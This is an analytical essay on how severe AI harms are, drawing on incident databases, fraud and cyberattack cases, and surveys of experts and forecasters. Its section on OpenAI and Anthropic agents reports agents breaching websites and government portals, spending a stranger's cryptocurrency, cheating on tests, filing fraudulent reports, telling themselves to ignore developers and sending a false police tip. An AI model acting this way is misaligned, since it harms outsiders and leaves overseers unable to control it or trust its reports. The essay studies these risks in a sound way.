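The AI Incident Database collects news stories found by editors and members of the public and groups them into numbered incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade the harm in those incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds and labels news events automatically, and *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with large news archives.

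| Collection | Size | How it finds cases | How it grades them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Numbered up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 | Public submissions and editors' research | Human labels on some incidents |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents | Takes them from the AI Incident Database | A language model rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels |
| OECD monitor | About 18,000 incidents and hazards at the start of October 2026 | Scans a feed of 150,000 news articles a day | A language model assigns a type and severity of harm |
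| RiskNet | 54,386 incidents from 2016 to 2025 | Scans news archives and existing databases | A language model assigns one of four legal risk levels |

The AI Incident Database has grown since July, and its page on *Large language model developers* now includes incident 1783.

The OECD's total is much larger partly because it includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. In late September 2026, the OECD monitor's new entries included a forecast that AI would force 11 million Americans to change occupation, and the risk warnings in Anthropic's investor prospectus. The monitor listed death among the harm types for the prospectus, although nobody had died. It can also count one event twice, because it is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and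 Hazards Monitor*.

RiskNet probably overcounts too. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 351 known incidents, it split them into 476. If it split incidents at the same rate across the whole dataset, the true number would be about 40,000. A commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI supplied two thirds of the reports.

RiskNet puts 18% of its incidents in a category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 12% under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. These shares are rough, because the categories assigned by a model often differed from those chosen by human experts. RiskNet's risk levels are even less useful for measuring severity, because they come from the European Union's AI Act, which grades how dangerous a use of AI is, not how much harm it did. The model's risk levels also matched the experts' in only 54% of test incidents.

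The number of news reports per incident in RiskNet roughly follows a power law. About 30% of incidents had one report, and the most reported incident had 151. These counts measure publicity rather than harm, since an embarrassing chatbot error can attract more coverage than a large theft.

All the collections show many more incidents than a few years ago. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 a year in the AI Incident Database until 2022 and 362 in 2025. But people also use AI far more, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally.

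### Money and lives lost to misuse

The best-known large fraud took place at Arup, a British engineering company. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues, then made 15 transfers totaling about $25.6 million. AI was probably decisive, because the employee had been suspicious of the email that came before the call. But criminals have long stolen similar sums by impersonating executives by email alone.

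Other cases are nearly as large or larger. In Taiwan, renovation contractors used AI-generated photographs of building work to obtain more than NT$400 million (roughly $13 million), according to the OECD monitor. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a purportedly AI-powered platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds, though that total covers many victims and AI may account for little of it. In smaller cases, an Ontario pensioner lost nearly $1 million after seeing a deepfake of Canada's prime minister, a father in Somerset lost £140,000, and a man in Indore lost about $2,000 to a caller using a relative's cloned voice.

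These losses range from thousands of dollars to tens of millions with no obvious gap, which is consistent with a heavy-tailed distribution. But a handful of cases chosen by journalists is not enough to estimate the tail's exponent.

The FBI has better totals. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints in 2025 that involved AI, with losses of about $893 million. That is an average of about $40,000 per complaint and about 4% of all the losses people reported to the centre that year. These figures depend on victims noticing that AI was involved, and they may not notice a good fake. Other scams only claim to use AI. The OECD monitor includes four entities that American regulators charged with taking more than $15 million from investors by advertising fake AI trading bots.

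Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of the targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Nobody has published an estimate of the loss. A state could have paid human hackers to do the same work, so AI may only have made the campaign cheaper and faster.

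In February 2026 the security company Gambit said that a hacker had used Claude in a larger theft, taking 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, including material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in.

Several people have used chatbots before attacking others, but there is much less evidence that the chatbots made the attacks worse. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police. This shows that a warning was missed, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to the killings. Atherton lists an allegation that ChatGPT aided the planning of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and a report that an attacker in Pirkkala, Finland, used it to plan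 a stabbing that injured three pupils. All three attackers used ordinary weapons, and people have committed similar attacks without AI.

The deadliest event in Atherton's list is an American strike that hit a primary school in Iran on February 28, 2026. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths. The database describes an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated". Even if AI helped select the target, hitting a school was probably a mistake, which would make the deaths neither misuse nor misalignment as defined here.

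### Misbehaving agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a page it set up after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Most of the cases date from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

Many of the cases involve cheating or concealment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that invented missing historical data, uploaded files to public websites without permission, and wrote themselves instructions to ignore the developer's messages. In the most recent case, on October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

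Other incidents affected outsiders. One model found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to complete a test, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI published two cases in October that it labelled critical. In one, a model bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, a model accessed and changed internal systems while looking up public data.

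The breach of an Australian Medicare portal had the greatest political consequences. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on June 18 an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on a site for health insurance statistics. The agent reached four government systems in all. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the activity in mid-August but did not tell the government until September 10, 84 days after the breach. It sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

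The Australian agency that received the email was also slow, taking four days to alert the country's cyber-intelligence service and another week to ask OpenAI for details. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the delays and worries in Canberra. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the hack "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

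Anthropic reported similar problems on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

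| Incident in 2026 | Date | Time until the developer found it | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | About two months | The agent accessed non-public files |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | More than two months | An unauthorised payment |
| Hugging Face | July | Days | The agents accessed limited private data |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months, including the time to report it | The tip was marked as spam |

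The slow detection is more worrying than the damage. Air and colleagues cite a figure of about ten days for how long companies typically take to notice human intruders, and these agents were running on their developers' own systems. An agent trying to copy itself or hide would have had plenty of time.

After a later incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. It had already paused the training of Astra for two weeks that summer, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes chief executive Sam Altman as explaining that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The September pause probably cost OpenAI more than the incident cost anyone else. A company's reaction is therefore a poor measure of the harm an incident caused, though it may accurately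 reflect how much worse the company thinks the incident could have been.

The agents in these cases mostly seem to have acted to complete a task or get a good score. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks earlier training probably rewarded successful cheating because the automated graders didn't detect it. The agents' limited aims help explain why the damage was small. These cases are much weaker evidence about a system that could always achieve its aims better with more power.

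### Both kinds of harm on one scale

MIT FutureTech, a research group, defines five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm and rates an event by its most severe harm. The table uses the group's thresholds for deaths and money, which are the easiest to apply.

| Level | Deaths or direct loss | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No serious injury; under $10,000 | Voice-cloning fraud in Indore | False police tip; download of hospital bed data |
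| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths; $10,000 to $1 million | Pirkkala stabbing; deepfake fraud in Ontario | Possibly Hugging Face and Medicare, counting the cost of the response |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths; $1 million to $100 million | Arup; the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State shootings, if AI contributed | Possibly suicides after conversations with chatbots |
| Severe | 100 to 1 million deaths; $100 million to $10 billion | Possibly the Mexican data theft, because of the number of people affected | None known |
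| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths; $100 billion or more | None | None |

The suicides matter most to the comparison between misuse and misalignment. In several lawsuits and news reports, families blame chatbots for encouraging a relative to die. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon, whose parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking. If a chatbot did this because training had made it sycophantic, as happened with GPT-4o, it was arguably pursuing an aim its developer didn't intend, and misalignment would already have killed people. If the chatbot merely failed to recognise a crisis, the death resulted from an error rather than misalignment. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened, and the person might have died anyway.

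Each level covers about a hundredfold range of financial loss, so a rating that is off by one level can greatly misstate the harm. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the MIT tool's rating might differ from a human's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Even so, a few misrated incidents could noticeably change the count at the highest severity levels, because so few incidents belong there.

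The result also depends on what counts as one event. The FBI's $893 million would be a severe loss if one criminal had caused it, but it is the total from about 22,000 complaints. Most of those would rate as negligible or minor if losses are as skewed as usual. The MIT tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many events.

The scale is least helpful at the top, where an attack that kills two million people and the extinction of humanity both count as "catastrophic". Even a complete record on this scale could not show whether harm from misalignment has a gap between very large and total.

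### Harm that the databases miss or misjudge

All four collections depend mainly on news reports. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that, for this reason, the true number of incidents is probably higher than the number reported. Editors' choices also affect the counts. Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, then searched for earlier ones and added a cluster of incidents. He cautions against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

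News coverage can also make the tail look heavier than it is, because large losses are more newsworthy. Suppose fraud losses follow a power law with an alpha of 1, and a loss ten times as large is three times as likely to make the news. Of the frauds that reach a given size, 10% would reach ten times that size, but about 30% of the reported ones would. An analyst who fitted a curve to the news reports would get an alpha of about 0.5 and greatly overestimate the chance of very large losses.

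Developers control most of the evidence on misalignment. OpenAI has published 19 cases, but a company that publishes none may have looked less carefully or kept quiet. Outside researchers also revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used to exchange tips on cheating in tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared. Fortune (2026) adds that the company did not say when it had learned of the edits.

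OpenAI has since promised to publish simple cases within six business days of deciding they are ready, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other organisations can take longer, and these are the most likely to have harmed outsiders. The deadlines also apply only to cases that someone has noticed. If detection still takes about two months, most incidents from October and November 2026 are not yet in the record.

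OpenAI's cases cluster in May and June, perhaps partly because of where the company looked. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed earlier training and tests and found the Medicare breach. A similar search of older logs, or of another company's logs, might turn up just as many cases.

The general databases cover this kind of event especially poorly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies no more than a few percent of incidents in any year as happening before a model's release, while many of OpenAI's cases happened during training or testing. Minor misbehaviour after release is also more common than the databases suggest. Researchers searched 183,420 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 11 incidents in its whole category of agents, cybersecurity and operational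 misuse from May to July 2026.

METR keeps a separate list of 44 incidents, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and scores them by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. In 25 of them the agent did both. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

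Some misuse also goes unreported. Spies try to keep their operations secret, and companies that pay a ransom often prefer not to disclose it. Anthropic could detect the Chinese campaign because the attackers used Claude on its servers. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a log of what they did. The record therefore overrepresents attackers who used commercial models and got caught, and they may be less skilled than the rest.

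AI's contribution is often unclear, even in well-known cases. Incident databases require only that AI was involved or that someone plausibly claims it was. Measuring the harm from misuse requires knowing how much worse AI made the event, and almost no entries include that information. Counting the full loss from every AI-assisted fraud overstates AI's effect, while leaving out frauds in which nobody noticed the AI understates it.

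Databases also rate near misses differently. The MIT tracker's scale rates an incident with no reported harm as negligible, even if it nearly caused a disaster. An older set of labels in the AI Incident Database treats harm that nearly happened as if it had happened, so an event in which a few people almost died can count as severe. Few incidents have labels of this kind. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that 214 had classifications from the related harm taxonomy.

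The OECD tries to distinguish actual harm from potential harm, but the distinction is hard to make. In a July 2026 entry on the escapes of OpenAI's agents, the OECD said there was no direct harm. In a September entry on a lawsuit over the same Hugging Face attack, it called the attack an incident because breaking into a computer system itself violates the law.

### Why the upper range is almost blank

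The incident record is good evidence about the lower range of severity. It shows that AI-assisted fraud is common, with losses that vary widely, and that current agents sometimes break rules, deceive people and attack outsiders without being told to. But minor misalignment failures are expected on both the heavy-tailed and the bimodal view, so finding many of them doesn't favour either.

The absence of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence. If each of OpenAI's 19 cases had an independent 15% chance of doing serious damage, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did. If all 1,618 entries in the AI Incident Database had carried the same risk of a total disaster, a risk much above 1 in 540 per entry would be hard to reconcile with the record. But most of those incidents could never have become a total disaster. Adding a thousand deepfake advertisements to the database would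 lower the estimated risk without making anyone safer. As in the test with 100 events, the evidence also can't rule out a separate cause of total harm that has not yet operated.

The record of misuse would have to be much longer to be likely to include the largest events, even if they come from the same distribution as the small ones. If ten AI-assisted frauds had each taken at least $25 million and alpha were 1, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them had reached $2.5 billion. The absence of a billion-dollar fraud therefore doesn't indicate an upper limit. The record contains no engineered epidemics, so it provides even less information about how severe they could be.

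The incident record also lags behind AI capabilities. Most of the incidents involve systems that could not have broken into a well-defended network without help, but some current models can. An incident rate from 2024 may describe how often incidents happen now, but it can't be used to estimate how much damage a more capable system would do in one.

Near misses could provide more information if investigators estimated how close each one came to disaster. Suppose that 20 agents escaped from tests and each had a 5% chance of causing a disaster. There would be about a 36% chance that all 20 escapes ended harmlessly, and a database of outcomes would then show 20 negligible events despite the high combined risk. But the 5% estimate has to come from judgement. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology worries that vague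 instructions could next time lead a swarm to attack hospitals instead of Hugging Face. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thinks existential risk gets more media attention than its likelihood justifies. The outcomes of the incidents so far cannot show which of them is right.

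## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers have also asked people how severe the harm could be. Several surveys asked about disasters of at least two sizes, so the answers imply how likely a smaller disaster is to become a larger one. Most groups thought a great disaster was much more likely to become total if AI caused it than if an engineered pathogen did, but specialists' answers don't fit that pattern.

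### Escalation in three surveys

Participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford guessed the chances of disasters before 2100 that would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives their median answers.

The forecasting website Metaculus has had questions on the same subject since 2018. In these questions, a catastrophe means the loss of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and near-extinction means a catastrophe that kills at least 95% within 25 years.

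Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament answered similar questions. Hadshar reports the results for AI, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports those for pathogens.

| Survey | Step | AI: chance of each size | AI: escalation | Pathogens: chance of each size | Pathogens: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2008 | A billion dead to extinction | 5%, 5% | 100% | 10%, 2% | 20% |
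| Metaculus, June 2022 | 10% dead to 95% dead | 3.06%, 1.56% | 51% | 2.21%, 0.07% | 3% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | 10% dead to 95% dead | 6.16%, 3.39% | 55% | 1.52%, 0.07% | 5% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 10% dead to under 5,000 alive | 2.13%, 0.38% | 18% | 0.8%, 0.01% | 1% |
| Tournament, specialists | 10% dead to under 5,000 alive | 12%, 3% | 25% | 3%, 1% | 33% |

In the last row, "specialists" means AI experts for AI and biorisk experts for engineered pathogens. The Metaculus figures for pathogens cover biotechnology in general.

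Each step multiplies the death toll by roughly ten. Under a power law with alpha 0.5, close to the value for wars, an event that reaches one step has about a 32% chance of reaching the next. Under the power law for terrorist attacks, the chance is 4%. The tournament's figures for AI, 18% and 25%, don't require two clusters of outcomes, because a continuous curve as heavy-tailed as the one for wars would give a higher figure. The 55% from Metaculus does suggest extra probability at the top of the scale, as does the 100% from Oxford, which implies no chance of an outcome between a billion deaths and extinction.

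Between June 2022 and September 2023, the Metaculus forecast for an AI catastrophe doubled, but the implied probability that such a catastrophe would escalate hardly changed.

### High escalation for technologies that didn't exist

The Oxford survey covered eight causes of disaster and three sizes, so it also gives some idea of the middle of the severity range.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | From a million to a billion | From a billion to extinction |
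|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 31% | 13% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 7% | 3% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |

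According to these answers, half of the AI disasters that kill at least a million people would kill fewer than a billion. The participants thus expected some AI disasters to fall in this middle range, and the gap appears only above a billion deaths.

People would deliberately use nanotechnology weapons, which would rely on machines the size of molecules. These weapons have an estimated 50% chance of escalating from a billion deaths to extinction, so a high figure is not unique to machines with aims of their own. The figure may be so high because many people imagined such weapons as self-replicating.

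The three highest escalation probabilities are all for technologies that nobody had built in 2008. People knew that past wars and pandemics had left survivors, but they had no such record for superintelligent AI or nanotechnology. They may have been right that new technologies would be worse, or they may have found total destruction easier to imagine because no past event contradicted it.

Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. That would make the medians too high, perhaps especially for extinction.

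### What a ratio of medians can hide

Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for a smaller disaster may not match any forecaster's probability that such a disaster would escalate to extinction, because the two medians can come from different people.

| Forecaster | Chance of a billion deaths | Chance of extinction | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2% | 10% |
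| Second | 4% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Third | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| Median | 4% | 2% | 10% |

Dividing the median chances gives 50%, although two of the three forecasters believe 10% and nobody believes 50%.

The tournament organisers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural events add up to about 0.47%. Superforecasters could have feared some other cause, but the difference could also arise because medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes.

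Rounding is another problem when the chances are small. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by nanotechnology at 0.02% and of near-extinction from it at 0.01%. These figures imply a 50% chance that such a catastrophe would lead to near-extinction, but the unrounded figures could give anything from 20% to 100%.

Metaculus avoids the first problem by asking for the escalation probability directly. In a question by Tamay in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, forecasters estimate the probability that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95%. In about October 2024, the median estimate from 226 forecasters was 68% and the mean was 60%. The 2023 figure was 55%, but it was weighted toward forecasters with better track records and the 2024 figures weren't, so the rise to 68% may not reflect a change of opinion.

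### Later disasters, and a steep last step

The 169 people in the 2022 tournament first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They also gave probabilities for 2030 and 2050, and the implied escalation probability for AI is higher for later dates.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

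This pattern makes sense if early AI systems could do great harm but would rely on people too heavily to wipe them out, while later systems might not rely on them so heavily. The figures for 2030 are unreliable, though, because superforecasters put the chance of extinction by then at one in a million, and few people can tell such a small chance from one ten times as large.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward the forecaster, so the organisers gave higher scores to people who correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a 1.82% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.088% chance of extinction, which implies only a 5% chance that a catastrophe would escalate to extinction. For the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of just five people, that chance was 8%.

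The 18% and 25% are too high if people who understand others' views are also better forecasters, but there isn't enough evidence to establish that they forecast better. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, which would help them predict one another's answers without making them better at predicting extinction.

For engineered pathogens, the tournament also asked about a smaller disaster, the death of more than 1% of people within five years.

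| Group | More than 1% dead | More than 10% dead | Under 5,000 alive | From 1% to 10% | From 10% to near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 20% | 1% |
| Biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% | 29% | 33% |

Both steps are roughly tenfold increases in deaths. The superforecasters thought the second step was far harder than the first, perhaps because a pathogen would have to reach many isolated people. The experts' probabilities fall by almost the same factor at each step, much as they would under a power law with alpha 0.5. Neither group's answers show a gap between large and total harm.

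The experts' last step is also the weakest evidence in the table. Only seven of the tournament's 14 biorisk experts answered the final survey, so one or two people could have changed the median considerably. The organisers did not ask for written reasons on the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens, because they worried that the answers might contain dangerous information. The experts' reasons for expecting so many catastrophes to end in extinction are therefore unknown.

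Some of the experts' other answers are hard to reconcile with a high risk. The median expert expected no biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, whereas superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks. Williams suggests that the experts may not have checked their estimates for particular kinds of attack against their overall estimates. Alternatively, they may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. In that case, part of the experts' 33% would be risk from misalignment.

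### What "AI" covers in these surveys

The older surveys don't separate misuse from misalignment. The Oxford question was how many people superintelligent AI would kill, and it didn't specify whether someone had ordered the killing. The tournament question was whether AI would cause extinction, which could include extinction caused by an AI obeying a terrorist. Metaculus specified an "artificial intelligence failure-mode", which sounds more like misalignment but could also cover failed safeguards against misuse.

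The mixture matters because misalignment catastrophes could be much more or much less likely than misuse catastrophes to become total, and the difference can't be inferred from a combined forecast. If half of the AI catastrophes that superforecasters expected were misuse, with the same 1% chance of becoming total as engineered pathogens, the misalignment half would need about a 34% chance to bring the overall figure to 18%. But if half of the AI experts' catastrophes were misuse, with the biorisk experts' 33% chance, the misalignment half would have only about a 17% chance.

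An AI-designed pandemic might count under both AI and engineered pathogens, so the two columns in the comparison table can overlap. Carlsmith's 40% concerns misalignment alone, but it is the probability that a trillion dollars of damage leads to permanent disempowerment, so it can't be compared with deaths from pathogens. The 2025 survey of biosecurity experts asked about only one size of epidemic.

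### The 2026 study of 272 experts

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked about misuse and misalignment separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, completed all three.

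The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. Of the experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

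The scale is nearly the same as the one used for the incident record. Level 5 begins above a million deaths or at $100 billion of damage, and also includes non-fatal outcomes such as global democratic collapse and a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
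| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The experts' estimates for weapons and misalignment differ by about four percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for weapons alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. By these estimates, misuse and misalignment are about equally likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The experts also expected ordinary safeguards to reduce both risks by a little under half.

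The categories still overlap somewhat. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to do harm, including in war. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures. The definition of misalignment includes conflict with human values in general, so one expert counted systems that serve their users but harm society as misaligned. Such cases are misuse as defined here if the user intends the harm.

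### Whether the experts saw a gap

Across the 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave substantial probability to the middle levels of severity as well as to catastrophe. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimates also put some probability on outcomes just below the most severe level.

Experts' mean severity for that risk was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, with 21% at level 5. If the other 79% were all at level 3, the mean would be only 3.42, so at least 7% must be at level 4, which means 100 to a million deaths or $100 million to $10 billion of losses. The true share is probably higher, because anything below level 3 must be offset by more at level 4. If 10% were at level 2, for example, at least 17% would have to be at level 4.

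Misalignment was not among the five risks with the highest means, so its mean was at most 3.44. This doesn't show whether there is a gap, and the experts' written comments include both views. One expert expected many narrow systems, each pursuing a limited goal such as profit or clicks, to cause "many smaller-scale misalignments". This expert said their distribution was less polarised than it would have been for a single superintelligence, which might be either aligned or catastrophic. Another expected misalignment to go undetected at first and thought a sustained attack on critical infrastructure was quite likely without new safeguards.

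The five-year horizon may explain part of this disagreement. People who expect harm from misalignment to be bimodal are mostly thinking of far more capable systems, so they could accept the first expert's forecast for 2030 and still hold that view about later decades.

Like the incident record, the study can't show a gap at the highest severities, because its top level has no upper limit. Saeri and colleagues point out that a permanent dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale also leaves out some losses, such as one of $50 billion, which is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

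It is also unclear how the experts measured harm. According to MIT FutureTech, they were asked how likely "each of the following levels of harm" was over the five years. Their points had to total 100, even though several levels could occur in that period. One expert might have considered only the worst single event, while another might have considered the total harm from all events.

At least one expert counted thousands of ordinary attacks together as a catastrophe. They spread the $100 billion threshold over five years, or $20 billion a year, and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already caused more damage than that. The 21% is therefore partly a forecast of how many attacks there will be and can't be read as the chance of one enormous attack.

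Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's (2026) summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asked how much the probabilities would change if the question covered every source of risk, not only AI. If they would change little, AI may just have become associated with risks that already existed.

### Anchoring, selection and track records

The format of the question may have raised the estimates for catastrophe. An expert with no idea how severe a harm would be might spread 100 points evenly over the five levels, which would give catastrophe 20%, close to the 21% figure for weapons. The experts clearly didn't all do this, because their averages differed between risks and fell when they assumed better safeguards. But having five options can lead people to put some points on each, and even with safeguards the figure for catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk.

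Saeri and colleagues also report means, while the Oxford survey and the tournament report medians. If 80% of experts said 5% and the other 20% said 85%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues did find sharp disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

Forecasters can also anchor on other people's answers. The Delphi experts saw charts of earlier answers before revising their own, and tournament participants earned rewards for predicting one another's forecasts. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also make a group look more certain than its evidence justifies. After the tournament, superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens was about a tenth of what it had been, while the biorisk experts' estimate had risen slightly.

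People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. The Oxford participants had come to a conference on global catastrophes. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. Some of the Delphi experts nominated themselves. The researchers could track 826 people who were invited directly or through colleagues, and 20% of them completed the survey.

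Metaculus's scoring gives users an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. The site awards points for accuracy, but nobody would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction, so a user who cares only about points does best by always forecasting survival. Users have joked about this strategy, but it probably has little effect on questions about 2100, since hardly any of today's users expect to receive those points anyway.

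More discussion does not seem to resolve the main disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

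Both the sceptics and the worried group expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon it would become far more capable than people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

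The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, and about whether AI would kill everyone this century.

Sceptics said they would take demonstrations of dangerous abilities more seriously than theoretical arguments. One of the most informative questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. Palisade's 2026 experiments on deliberately vulnerable servers demonstrated part of this.

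All the forecasts in the comparison table are now at least three years old, and the Delphi experts answered before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Those events are reasons to expect more capable attackers, both people misusing AI and misaligned AIs. They provide little evidence about whether a disaster that had already killed hundreds of millions of people would go on to kill more.

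No group has a track record on that question. Superforecasters earned their name mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years, and in the 2025 biorisk survey most of them and most of the experts were wrong about how soon AI would pass a virology test. Many of the tournament's shorter-term questions will resolve by 2030 and show which group better understood the pace of AI progress, but that won't establish which group is right about who would survive a catastrophe in 2090.
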